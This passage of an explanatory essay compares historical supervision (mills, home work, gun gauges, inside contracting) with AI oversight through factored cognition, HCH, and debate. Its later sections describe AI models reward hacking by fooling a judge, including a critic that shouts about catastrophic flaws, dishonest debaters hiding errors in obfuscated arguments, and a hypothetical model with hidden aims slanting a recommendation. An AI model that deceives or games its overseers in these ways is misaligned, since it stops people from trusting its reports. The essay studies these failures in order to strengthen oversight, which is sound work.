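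Clark's figures also compare different groups of people. Perhaps those who went into factories were willing to work long hours anywhere, while many of those who stayed at home had a small farm or children to look after. Measuring the effect of the workplace itself would require assigning people at random to work at home or in a factory.

### A modern test of working at home

Atkin, Schoar and Shinde (2023), in *Working from Home, Worker Sorting and Development*, compared home and office work among data-entry workers in Chennai, India. They set up their own business, asked applicants whether they preferred to work at home or in the office, and then assigned them at random, so many did not get their choice. The main results cover 235 workers, who all had identical laptops, the same tasks and pay, and a 35-hour week for eight weeks. The office group worked fixed hours. The home group chose their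 own hours and came in every Monday to hand in finished work and collect more, much as outworkers had done on Saturdays.

People assigned to work at home typed 18 per cent fewer correct entries per minute than those assigned to the office. About two-thirds of the gap was there on the first day, and the rest appeared because the office workers learned faster. The gap was 30 per cent on the harder tasks. Because people were assigned at random, these figures measure the effect of the location rather than the kind of person who chooses it.

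An employer who let typists choose where to work would have underestimated how much the office helped, because faster typists tended to prefer home, where people were less productive. In tests before the assignment, those who preferred home were 12 per cent faster than those who preferred the office. They also lost more by working at home, where they were 27 per cent less productive than in the office, compared with 13 per cent for those who preferred the office.

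This last result doesn't fit Clark's explanation well. If people used the workplace to make up for a lack of self-control, those who benefited most from the office should have been the keenest to work there. But Atkin and colleagues found that the pattern was especially strong among workers with children or other family responsibilities. Some of them may have known they would work better in the office but needed to be at home.

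It is also unclear how much supervision contributed to the 18 per cent. Atkin and colleagues deliberately kept it as similar as possible in the two places. Everyone met a manager weekly and could ask for help, and the software recorded everyone's output. The home laptops took a photograph every 15 minutes to check that the right person was typing. People at home were idle for slightly more of their logged time, but this explained only a small part of the gap. Noise and interruptions seem likely to have mattered more. The trial also capped everyone at 35 hours, whereas much of the extra output in Clark's mills came from longer hours. He estimates that factory workers would have worked only 45 to 53 hours a week if they had kept the habits of the hand trades, instead of the 60 to 70 that mills required.

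The effect of home working also depends on the home. Atkin and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier trial at a Chinese travel agency, where staff became more productive at home. Those workers had volunteered, had at least six months' experience at the firm, and had a private room. A spinner's cottage was probably more like the crowded homes in Chennai, but the 18 per cent figure was measured on typing and can't be used as an estimate for eighteenth-century spinning.

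Both Indian and British employers found that people wanted compensation for leaving home. In the early rounds of the Chennai trial, 40 of the 50 people who wanted to work at home but were randomly assigned to the office quit immediately. The problem went away after Atkin and colleagues introduced stricter screening and a bonus worth about a week's earnings. Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) offered short data-entry jobs to women in 1,670 households in West Bengal. When the job was in an office, 15 per cent took it, compared with 48 per cent when they could work at home while looking after children, though interruptions made them less productive. This may help explain why putting-out lasted so long, since a merchant who needed thousands of spinners could accept slower work if most of them would never have come to a mill.

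### Mills that had everything except experience

Some historians think machines and supervision both help explain the move into factories. *Technology Adoption and Productivity Growth* (Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer, 2020) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argued that employers had to decide on their machinery, the effort they demanded and the way they paid people all at once. It also cites Thomas Geraghty's work for the idea that machines made supervision more necessary, because the new equipment was complicated and expensive and each person's work depended on what others were doing. In a spinning mill, cotton passed continuously from one machine to the next, so the speed of the whole line limited what any one person could produce. That made it harder to tell who was slacking and harder to pay by the piece. Some employers paid whole teams, and others hired and paid entire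 families as a unit, which left some of the supervision to the parents.

Langlois is less sure that workers were watched because their output was hard to measure, since one textile worker's output was often easy to tell from another's. Many weaving mills kept paying by the piece. He thinks the cost of the machines was the more important reason for watching people. As the market for cloth grew, it became worthwhile to buy machines that could produce large quantities cheaply, and leaving them idle was then expensive.

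If machines and good management depended on each other, a mill with modern machines and poor management should have done badly. Juhász and colleagues looked for this in surveys of mechanised French cotton-spinning mills, covering 340 mills in 1806 and 528 in about 1840. They compared these with paper mills and metalworks, which were also adopting new technology. Paper and metal producers had worked in central plants for centuries, but cotton spinners had only recently moved out of their homes, so any trouble caused by the move to factories should have shown up in cotton.

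Output per worker in the cotton mills, adjusted for prices, rose by 82 per cent between 1806 and 1840, compared with 68 per cent in metallurgy from 1811 and 33 per cent in paper from 1794. More revealingly, the gap between good and bad cotton mills narrowed. In 1806 a mill at the 90th percentile of productivity produced 8.7 times as much per worker as one at the 10th. By 1840 the ratio was 3.2. Most of the improvement came from new, better mills replacing very unproductive ones. In metallurgy and paper, good and bad plants both improved.

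Early owners seem to have struggled with how to design a mill. The height and shape of the buildings varied almost at random at first, then became more uniform as owners learned which designs worked. A mill needed enough light, enough room between machines, and a way to carry power to every floor. In Britain, only a few millwrights knew how to build the gearing. In the early period, new mills tended to be more productive than older ones, even after Juhász and colleagues adjusted for newer equipment. If the main problem had been learning to use the machines, the older mills should have been more productive.

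All the mills in these surveys had spinning machines and workers in one place, but that was evidently not enough to make them productive. The study does not compare mills with cottages, and it cannot separate the effects of bad supervision from those of a badly designed building. It supports Mokyr's view that owners had to learn how to combine people and machines, but it does not show how much of this learning was about supervision.

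### How much supervision can explain

If supervision and machinery each make the other more valuable, no single share of the factory's success can be credited to supervision. Suppose that supervising hand workers would save an employer 2 pence on a piece of cloth, unsupervised machines would save 10 pence, and supervised machines would save 20. Supervision is then worth 2 pence to an employer without machines and 10 pence to one with them. Both figures are correct, so historians could reasonably disagree about how important supervision was, depending on whether they started from the employer with machines or the one without.

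Evidence from hand workshops suggests that employers usually gained little from closer supervision. They could have supervised knitters and handloom weavers much more closely than they did, but those who tried it before powered machinery generally found that it did not pay. In most branches of textiles, preventing theft and bad work does not seem to have been enough to justify a factory, especially as theft continued inside factories.

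Supervision became much more valuable once there were expensive machines to keep busy. Clark's estimate of a third more output per week is probably the best guide to the effect of supervision, but it is more likely to be too high than too low, because some of the difference may have come from the kind of people who took factory jobs and some from getting away from distractions at home. Overseers raised output largely by making people work longer and more regular hours, which is a different task from finding out whether a spinner had kept an ounce of wool.

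## Gun parts made to gauge by separate workers

Unlike a hank of yarn, a gun part had to fit other parts, which might come from several different shops. Measuring each part separately, as the worsted inspectors did with yarn, helped only if somebody had worked out which measurements would make the parts fit together. For a long time gunmakers relied on skilled men who filed the parts until they fit. In the nineteenth century the United States Army tried to eliminate most of this filing by using gauges, templates that let anyone test a part, whoever had made it.

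### Filing to fit in Birmingham

In Birmingham, a centre of English gunmaking, a "gun maker" often made little himself. He collected parts from specialists and put them out again to "setters-up", who assembled and finished the guns. Mapping Birmingham's *Artisan Districts* (2014), a local history page, lists barrel welders, borers, stock makers and bayonet forgers among the specialists, who worked in separate premises. The Firearms Technology Museum cites a 1767 directory with 62 gunmaking workshops in the town, including eight that made or filed barrels and eleven that specialised in locks, the mechanisms that fire the guns. Many locks came from Wolverhampton and Willenhall, some miles away.

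Parts made by so many workers seldom fitted together when they arrived. Inside a gun's lock, a catch called the sear drops into a notch in a rotating piece called the tumbler and holds it there until the shooter pulls the trigger. If the notch is too shallow, the gun may go off by itself, and if it is too deep, the trigger is hard to pull. A fitter tried the pieces together, filed a little off one and tried again until they fitted. The parts were hardened only after that, because a file hardly cuts hardened steel.

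The fitter handled all the parts of a gun, so this worked well for parts that were sound separately but did not fit together. But it also hid the part makers' mistakes from the buyer, who saw only a gun that worked. Because the fitter had matched each part to its neighbours, a spare from another gun would probably need filing too.

*English Gunmakers 18th Century* (2014) describes a lawsuit in which the defendant, a gunmaker called Hirst, argued that gunmaking had split into 21 trades and that London's masters merely screwed the parts together, which took very little skill. His description was hardly neutral, since he was defending himself and had made a whole gun alone to impress the court.

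### Pattern guns and their faults

An army that wanted thousands of similar guns usually gave the maker a pattern, one finished gun to copy. *Contract for pistols between McHenry and Simeon North*, in the Papers of the War Department, gives the terms of an American order of 1800. North, a Connecticut scythe maker who had turned to pistols, would get six dollars for each pistol that matched the pattern and nothing for any that an inspector rejected as different.

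This left the inspector to decide how close a match had to be, and the patterns themselves were unreliable. In 1798 an official complained that the pattern muskets in the government's offices differed from the one workers were copying at the Springfield Armory, a government gun factory in Massachusetts. According to *A Pattern To Work By* (1984), even the stud that held the bayonet was in a different place.

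A pattern could also be a bad design. Southard (2024), in *Simeon North Pattern 1811 pistols*, describes how the Secretary of War chose one of North's pistols in 1811 and had his department's seal fixed to it. Officials signed a contract for 2,000 copies while the inspector, Marine Wickham, was away. When Wickham returned, he reported numerous defects in a similar sample, then found the same ones in the sealed pattern.

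North's next large contract, in 1813, required him to make 20,000 pistols in five years, at seven dollars each. The pistols had to be so exactly alike that any part of one would fit any other, a much stricter requirement than resemblance. *Simeon North and the U.S. Model 1813 Pistol* (Starbuck, 2002) prints the text of the contract. The government advanced him $20,000 and paid the rest only as inspectors passed the pistols. North was not an outworker, since he ran his own factory, but the Army, like a merchant in the putting-out system, had difficulty seeing how he worked.

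North probably did not achieve what the contract asked for. A Connecticut congressman who visited his shop in 1812 had reported that the main parts were interchangeable, but Southard describes him as perhaps North's greatest asset in winning government work. The best evidence from the contract itself is a remark that North fitted every part to the same lock. This amounts to using one lock as a gauge, which should have made the parts more alike. But Malone, Raber and colleagues point out in *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (1989) that the remark doesn't show how well the parts fitted, or whether a lock assembled from random parts worked. Southard regards North's invention of interchangeable parts as a legend, and places North's pistols at an intermediate stage, when parts were similar enough to need only a little filing.

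### How the gauges worked

After the War of 1812, the Army's Ordnance Department tried to set a more objective standard than a pattern and an inspector's eye. A gauge maker at Springfield filed a piece of metal by hand, repeatedly trying it against a part from a model musket until the fit felt right. If he took off too much, he had to start over. He could not work from written dimensions because the armory had no graduated rulers. Its 1834 inventory included just one straight edge.

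The finished gauge might be a mould for the outline of a part, a slot for its thickness, or a short piece of screw thread. A go/no-go gauge for the bore of a barrel was a pair of plugs marking the lower and upper limits, and a barrel passed if the smaller plug slid in and the larger one did not. If the plugs are 0.540 and 0.549 inch across, a barrel that passes must have a bore between those figures. An inspector can establish this in seconds without trusting the man who bored the barrel, much as someone can use a computer to check a mathematical proof without trusting its author.

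Most of the early gauges relied more on the inspector's judgment. A pin that is much too thin will go into a plain hole just as a correctly sized one will, so someone has to judge how loosely it sits. Malone and colleagues found that from 1823, inspectors of muskets from private contractors used about eleven gauges, and only the bore gauge was go/no-go. By about 1840 a set had 66 gauges and covered every part of the musket, but with nearly all of these gauges the inspector still had to judge the fit.

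By 1835 Springfield had enough gauges for each workman to test his own parts. Malone and colleagues infer that somebody then checked every part at each stage that fixed one of its dimensions. These checks could catch a badly drilled plate before anyone spent time filing it. Most workmen earned piece rates and lost money on rejected parts, so they had a reason to use the gauges. Private contractors mostly had to rely on pattern guns until after 1840, when the Army began regularly supplying them with manufacturing gauges.

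An unusually thorough inspection in 1828 showed that a gun could work even when its parts were far from standard. At the Pittsburgh arsenal, Captain R. L. Baker and Benjamin Moor, the master armorer, examined 100 Springfield muskets from 1819 and 1820, measuring about 280 dimensions on each lock. All but one of the locks worked, so a buyer who only tried each lock would have accepted 99 of them. But when Baker and Moor took five locks apart and tried seven parts from each in the other four, only 51 of the 140 swaps succeeded. The sears fitted in 14 of 20 attempts, the tumblers in 10, and the pans, which held the priming powder, in none. The force needed to pull the trigger also varied from 7 pounds to 27.

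### The test of Hall's rifles

John Hall, a gunmaker from Maine, had promised something close to what North's contract demanded. AmmoLand's *This Day in History* reports that he said workers could take apart a thousand of his guns, throw the pieces in a heap and rebuild the guns from whatever they picked up. In 1819 he got a government contract to make 1,000 rifles at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, home of the other national armory.

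Hall spent the first years on machinery and finished none of the rifles before 1824. The National Park Service's *John H. Hall* says he built drop-hammers, drilling machines and several kinds of cutting machine, among other equipment. The American Precision Museum's *John H. Hall* adds that his milling machines had guides and stops that let boys make parts accurately. Hall also had a set of 63 gauges for checking the parts, but his results can't be credited to gauges alone, because the machines made it easier to repeat a shape.

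Friction between Hall and the armory's superintendent led Congress to ask for an inquiry in 1826. According to the National Firearms Museum, a commission took 100 rifles apart, mixed up the pieces and reassembled them on 100 new stocks (the wooden bodies of the guns) without any trouble. The new stocks made the test harder because nobody could have shaped them beforehand to fit particular sets of metal parts.

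The original evidence is weaker than this account suggests. According to Malone and colleagues, the examiners' report of January 1827 clearly establishes that the stocks were interchangeable, but only implies that the metal parts were. The examiners described taking apart the receivers, which house the firing mechanism, but did not explicitly describe how they rebuilt them from mixed pieces. This omission matters because the small parts of a firing mechanism were the hardest to make alike. Malone and colleagues do think other sources provide better evidence for Hall, and the Ordnance Department accepted his rifle as interchangeable in 1827.

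The later production of Hall's rifle is more relevant to work in separate places. By 1834 Simeon North was making the rifle in Connecticut with gauges of his own design, and his parts reportedly fitted rifles from Harpers Ferry. In 1987 the curator Stuart Vogt and Robert Gordon, a co-author of the Springfield study, exchanged a breech block that North had made in 1832 with one made at Harpers Ferry in 1838, and each fitted the other's rifle. This is direct evidence that two distant shops could work to the same standard, though one successful exchange can't establish that thousands of parts would fit. The Army still kept an inspector at North's works when he made carbines of Hall's design.

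### Thirty years and several thousand gauges

Springfield took more than thirty years to make a fully interchangeable musket. In 1848 its assemblers were still filing lock parts a little to make them run smoothly. By 1849 the parts were similar enough for the armory to harden them before assembly, which meant they no longer needed much fitting.

The system was expensive to maintain. The M1842 musket needed 56 inspection gauges, the rifle of 1873 needed 154, and the rifle in use in 1916 needed 1,924. In 1872 Springfield had 6,725 gauges worth $42,031, more than any other kind of tool it owned. By 1878 inspection accounted for 9 per cent of the labour in making a rifle. Until the Civil War, interchangeable guns were no cheaper than guns the Army could buy from contractors. Malone and colleagues also find little evidence that interchangeable parts made field repairs easier, though officers had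 often promised they would.

Standardised parts did eventually save labour in assembly. During the First World War, American factories made a rifle for Britain, which skilled workers assembled by picking out parts that happened to fit. The factories then made a similar rifle for the United States with standardised parts, and one person could assemble more than five times as many of these. The price also fell from about $30 to $26, but the factories had already paid for most of their machinery under the British contract. Private manufacturers often stopped well short of full interchangeability because selecting parts was cheaper than making all of them identical. The Army could pursue uniformity further because it was spending public money on a single kind of product.

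### Bad barrels that were the right size

A gauge detects only errors in the dimension it measures. A barrel could have the correct bore and still burst because of a bad weld or poor iron, so the armory fired every barrel twice with a heavy charge of powder. In 1844 an ordnance officer, P. V. Hagner, found otherwise invisible bad welds by filling barrels with water and raising the pressure to 7,000 pounds per square inch. Measuring firing pins would likewise not have revealed the problem in 1891, when a supplier sent Springfield castings of the wrong alloy, which would have made the pins too soft to keep their shape.

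More careful gauging also could not correct a bad design, because it only made the copies more uniform. The Army's 1903 rifle had a cleaning rod that doubled as a bayonet. Springfield had already supplied rifles to the troops when President Theodore Roosevelt called the bayonet "about as poor an invention as I ever saw". The Army stopped production and altered the existing rifles.

The gauges could be wrong or stricter than necessary. Springfield spent nearly seven years designing gauges for a Colt pistol from its official drawings, and in 1932 discovered that Colt's parts did not fit them. The pistols worked well, so the Army changed the gauges. At a factory in Eddystone, Pennsylvania, the chief inspector kept an accurate rifle made entirely of rejected parts as a warning to fussy inspectors. People discovered these mistakes because they could fire the finished guns.

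Workers' pay also depended on their parts passing the gauge, which gave them a reason to deceive the inspector. At Springfield, inspectors worked in the same shops and under the same foremen as the men whose parts they checked, and managers worried about favouritism and hidden failures. Between 1906 and 1908 the armory moved inspectors into separate rooms and forbade them to mix with the workers. By 1911 workers had to hand in everything at the end of each day, finished or not, so that they could not secretly dispose of spoiled parts.

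### Contractors inside the factory

Many private gun factories went further than leaving inspection to foremen and used inside contracting, in which a skilled worker ran one part of production on the company's premises. The contractor hired his own workers and sold their output to the company by the piece. *The Inside Contract System* (1952) examines the arrangement at the Winchester Repeating Arms Company in New Haven, Connecticut. By 1880 Winchester had separate contractors for forging, drilling, machining, filing and finishing gun barrels and for fitting their sights. In 1881, 48 per cent of the people in its gun shop worked for contractors.

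A Winchester contractor received day pay plus whatever remained after he had covered his costs. Suppose he sold the company 1,000 parts for $500, paid his workers $400, and kept $100. If he found a quicker method and cut his wage bill to $350, he kept $150, and the company still paid $500 for the same parts. The company could use gauges to confirm that the parts were the right size, but not to learn about the new method or how the contractor treated his workers. He had a reason to hide the saving if he thought the company would lower the price it paid him.

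Contracting could be very profitable. One contractor averaged $10,380 a year between 1881 and 1893, more than any Winchester official except the president. Contractors could also give jobs to friends and relatives. Colt eventually set minimum wages that its contractors had to pay. So a manufacturer could own the workplace and still leave workers' pay, and much else about the job, to a contractor.

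Winchester's managers later replaced the contractors with salaried foremen, confident that this would be cheaper. The superintendent was surprised that costs rose in practically every case, though usually not by much. His surprise suggests that managers had not understood how the contractors kept their costs down, even though the work was done in their own factory. Perhaps a salaried foreman had less reason to save money. The superintendent thought the change worthwhile anyway, because "the Company had better control of the job". In 1910 Winchester set up a cost-accounting department.

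## Factored cognition: answering a question no worker sees whole

In factored cognition, someone has to divide a hard question into smaller ones before anyone can answer them, whereas gunmakers already knew which parts a musket needed when they sent out the work. AI researchers took up the idea in the late 2010s as a possible way to supervise AI systems on work that no single person could check.

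### Copies of Hugh

A worker who receives a question can answer it or split it into smaller ones. Each smaller question goes to another worker, who sees that question but not the one it came from, and who can split it again. Once a question is easy enough to answer directly, the worker answers it and returns the answer to the worker who sent it. Workers who split a question combine the answers they get back into one answer and return it the same way.

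In *Factored Cognition*, the research group Ought, which ran experiments on the idea, imagines a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes of its own. If each of those copies can call on 100 more, 10,101 workers take part. Together they work for about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, though nobody works for longer than 15 minutes.

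Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, took this to its limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man called Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody could build it, but he saw it as a precise way to describe what a person would conclude after a great deal of thought. Developers might approximate it by recording how people split and answer small questions, training a model to imitate them, and running many copies of the model.

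For example, Hugh might want to know whether electric bicycle sales grew faster in Asia or in Europe in 2025. With invented figures, his tree could look like this:

- Did sales grow faster in Asia or in Europe? *Europe.*
  - By how much did sales grow in Asia? *5 per cent.*
    - What were sales in Asia in 2024? *40 million.*
    - What were sales in Asia in 2025? *42 million.*
  - By how much did sales grow in Europe? *10 per cent.*
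    - What were sales in Europe in 2024? *5 million.*
    - What were sales in Europe in 2025? *5.5 million.*

The four copies at the bottom each look up a number, the two in the middle each work out a percentage, and Hugh compares the percentages. Every step is easy to check, but Turkey could cause an error here, as it did in the market report. If the copy who looked up Europe's sales for 2025 included half a million bicycles sold in Turkey, and the copy who looked up 2024 left Turkey out, European sales did not grow at all. The copy who worked out Europe's percentage could have prevented the mistake by defining Europe in his questions, but only if he had realised that the definition mattered.

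A reader of Christiano's post objected that many different machines might fit the definition of HCH, some of them strange. For instance, if Hugh always passed his question to the machine and repeated its reply, any reply would fit the definition. Practical versions can avoid this by giving each worker a budget that shrinks at every level, so that some worker eventually has to answer directly.

### The case for narrow parts

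Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) argues that people should supervise the process by which an AI system reaches an answer, and rely less on how the answer turns out. In its example, someone wants to know whether iron supplements would help them. They could decide which benefit they care about, search for studies, discard any that were badly designed or tested people very different from them, and summarise the rest. Someone can check each step today, but finding out whether the advice was good might take years. Engineers likewise expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them.

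Judging a system only by outcomes also encourages reward hacking, and a more capable system would have more ways to interfere with the measurement. Ought hopes developers could avoid this by building a system from parts whose jobs people understand, and judging each part on how well it does its job. Some evidence for this comes from mathematics, where CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, reports that feedback on each step of a solution has worked significantly better than feedback on the final answer.

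A narrow task also limits what a worker could do if it had aims of its own. Suppose a model would steer a company towards a particular supplier if it could. If it wrote the whole purchasing report, it could choose the comparison, slant the evidence and make the recommendation. A subagent that sees only twelve prices to convert into euros does not know which supplier is which, or even that the company is choosing one. It could return wrong numbers, but another worker could quickly redo the conversion. To change the recommendation reliably, several workers would have to make errors that favoured the same supplier without seeing each other's work, and each error would be in a short task that somebody could check. This protection is weaker if all the workers are copies of one model, because they might share a bias and slant their work the same way without communicating.

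### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to advanced AI in general. He proposed thinking of very capable AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a component. Some services would develop new services, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task without relying on one all-purpose agent. Earlier studies had usually imagined very capable AI as a single agent pursuing its own goals.

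Drexler argues that a translation service could use broad knowledge of the world to improve its translations and still do nothing except translate. Developers would limit its task and the information and resources it received. Drexler also expected many risks to remain. Bad actors could misuse services, somebody could use them to build a dangerous general agent, and researchers still had to work out how to prevent a collection of services from behaving like one.

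AI has since developed somewhat differently. The subagents in a pipeline are often copies of one general model with different instructions, so most of them could do other work. Their instructions and permissions keep them to their tasks.

Developers may also have good commercial reasons to undo the divisions. Ought warned that developers can nearly always improve a system's score on a single measure by training all its parts together, but that the parts then stop making sense individually. For example, MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi, has a neural network that appears to model how the game unfolds. Because its developers trained all its networks together to win, that network need not represent the game in a way that anyone could interpret. In image recognition and language processing, systems trained as a whole replaced earlier structured systems because they worked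 much better.

### Film reviews, one step at a time

Ought's early experiments used people as the workers. The most informative, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), tested whether people with very little context could tell a good argument from a bad one.

An Ought employee read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using a few subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second person who had read the review chose quotations to rebut each step.

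The judges saw each step without the rest of the argument. For some steps they saw the main claim with its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. For others they saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. Many people judged more than one step of the same argument, so Ought asked whether the other steps had influenced them and excluded their judgments if they said yes. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if all its steps did. The analysis covered 2,722 judgments of 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones.

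People who saw only the main claim did no better than chance, so they were not relying on what they already knew about films. With the full arguments, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. That made it right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Simpler arguments that went straight from quotations to the main claim got 65 per cent, and Ought could not establish that the extra level in the full arguments helped.

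These scores are probably too high, because Ought chose the rule for combining judgments after seeing the data. The rule that produced the 69 per cent score came close to giving the most sceptical judge of each step a veto. A less extreme rule passed a step if the judgment a quarter of the way up from the lowest was above 50 per cent, and with that rule the method got 59 per cent right. The choice of rule made a large difference because judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

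The individual mistakes are more useful than the scores. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists, supported by quotations calling them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered across the review and would not fit in a 200-character rebuttal. In another case, the subclaims suggested that a reviewer was excited to see a film spread despite a ban in China. The main claim added that the reviewer was glad its political statement had spread, when the reviewer admired its artistic treatment of history. The judges didn't notice that the subclaims failed to support this addition. Ought studied nine false claims that had passed and thought that eight did so partly because the judges failed to notice missing evidence.

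Ought concluded that the method could identify some bad arguments but was brittle, even for arguments of one to five steps. The group expected that larger trees, better instructions and rebuttals in people's own words would help. It also warned against applying the results to claims in general, because its staff had written the claims and the arguments, and had chosen claims that suited arguments of this size.

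The experiment is now mostly of historical interest, because a current model can read a whole film review at once. But missing context is still a problem when the material is too large for one worker. Researchers soon tried similar methods with language models. The research group EleutherAI had GPT-3, a 2020 model, break up arithmetic problems that it could not otherwise solve. In 2022 Ought released a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that divide a question among many calls to a language model. Commercial products now do this routinely. When each small step has a definite right answer, a major concern is how errors add up over a long chain.

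### Faults that nobody can find

A tree of questions can be too large for people to check. If workers split every question into ten parts, five times over, they end up with 100,000 questions at the bottom. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge. One version follows a single path through the tree: a critic picks the part of the argument it thinks is wrong, then a part of that part, and so on. After five choices, the judge has only one small question to settle.

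This works only if the critic can find the wrong part. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that it often cannot, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. When they had people debate physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, although neither could find the mistake.

Their simplest illustration uses prime numbers. A debater who insists that 8,051 (which is 83 × 97) is prime can claim that it has no factor from 2 to 44 and none from 45 to 89. (There is no need to go higher, because any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root.) A critic can refute the second claim by pointing to 83. Barnes and Christiano's own example is RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. A quick test could show that it was not prime, but nobody had found its factors, so the critic would know that one of the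 two claims was false but not which.

A debater can use the same trick to defend any false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is wrong: the first if A is false, because in logic a false statement implies anything, and the second if A is true. The critic has to find out whether A is true to know which. The debater can then split both claims in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false, and a judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

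An honest argument may look very similar. It can also be long, and a mistake in any step might ruin it, so a dishonest critic can always claim that it contains a mistake somewhere. A judge who checks a few steps will find them correct in the honest argument and almost certainly correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano accept that judges could learn to recognise the prime-number trick, but they found nothing that distinguished the dishonest physics arguments from honest ones. They expected the same problem in trees of cooperating workers such as HCH.

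They concluded that people can trust a large argument only if random checks would probably find a fault if the argument were wrong. Either the argument has to be fairly short, or it has to be robust enough that only many faults would make it wrong. A proof may lack that robustness, because a single false step can make all of it worthless. Yarn inspection in Yorkshire met the second condition. A spinner who wanted to keep an ounce of wool from every pound had to take a little from many hanks, so an inspector could catch her by measuring a few.

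### Making the other side find the fault

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to locate the mistake. One model, the prover, splits a claim into parts, and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part whose estimate it expects to be wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this on the chosen part until they reach a question that a person can judge. The prover gains more when the estimator's error is larger, but loses if the prover named the wrong direction.

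A prover might falsely claim that a huge number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor, and claims that each range is empty. The estimator can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and still be certain that at least one is false, just as each ticket in a ten-ticket raffle will probably lose but one has to win. To gain much, the prover would have to point to the range with the factor, and it does not know which one that is either. If it picks an empty range, the estimate was wrong by only 10 percentage points. If it then divides that range into ten, the next estimates are wrong by about one point.

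Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator, using computation comparable to the prover's, can prevent a dishonest prover from gaining much on average. But an honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts do not greatly affect the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

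If 40 out of 60 studies find a drug effective, 10 of those 40, or a quarter, would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the conclusion that most studies favour the drug has at most a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, even if several studies share the same flaw. For a proof with 1,000 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 1,000, and 99 per cent reliability at each step guarantees nothing about the reliability of the whole proof.

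The method rejects delicate arguments even when they are correct, because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is safer than accepting false arguments, but it would exclude many mathematical proofs, and probably any plan in which every step has to succeed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might give machine-checkable proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use the new method for claims that depend on a lot of imperfect evidence.

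The prover also needs at least one way of splitting the problem in which it can answer every part correctly, and the method takes human judgment on the smallest questions as the standard of truth. The results concern average rewards across many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. Training could also require a lot of computation, because the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With five levels, that is about a thousand debates if ρ is 4, and a hundred thousand if ρ is 10.

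The main theorem in the paper's first version had an error because the paper defined stability incorrectly. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the error. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists but does not give developers a practical way to make one, since the procedure in the proof requires already knowing the right answers. Developers would have to rely on training to find one.

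### Training models to debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried this training with small language models, without success. The prover and estimator both started as copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They debated answers to reading-comprehension questions about long passages, and more capable models judged the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did not clearly learn either. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

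Guan and Hou do not consider this a refutation of the theory. They think the main problem was that rewards which should favour honest play in theory did not teach the models to play honestly. With such small models and shallow trees, though, it is hard to rule out that the models were too weak. Guan and Hou also did not test obfuscated arguments, so their results don't show whether the method can handle them.

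Simpler debates have gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe a Google DeepMind experiment in which one model solved maths problems, a second criticised the solutions, and a third judged whether they were correct. When the researchers trained a solver without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising, but the solver's accuracy peaked and then fell as it learned to fool the judge. Training with a critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between that peak and the best accuracy the researchers got by training on the correct answers. But the critic also learned to fool the judge, by using capital letters and declaring that solutions had catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments, so the researchers limited the length of the critic's responses.

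The solver in that experiment wrote each solution as a whole, so the result does not show whether dividing the work would have helped, but it does suggest that the quality of the judge matters. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debates with a setup in which the judge heard from only one model. Debate helped only when the judge was above a certain level of ability, so giving a weak judge a smaller question may not be enough.

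## A million-step puzzle and a thousand-agent proof

Debate depends on a good judge because many questions have no quick test. In some jobs, though, every piece has a right answer, and these jobs show how far people can divide work when they can catch bad pieces. In 2025, researchers got language models to solve a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. A year later, Anthropic had 1,000 agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. The puzzle system kept the most common of several answers to the same question, whereas Anthropic used a program that accepts only valid proofs. If copies of a model all make the same mistake, voting keeps the wrong answer, but the program still rejects the invalid proof.

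### One move per subagent

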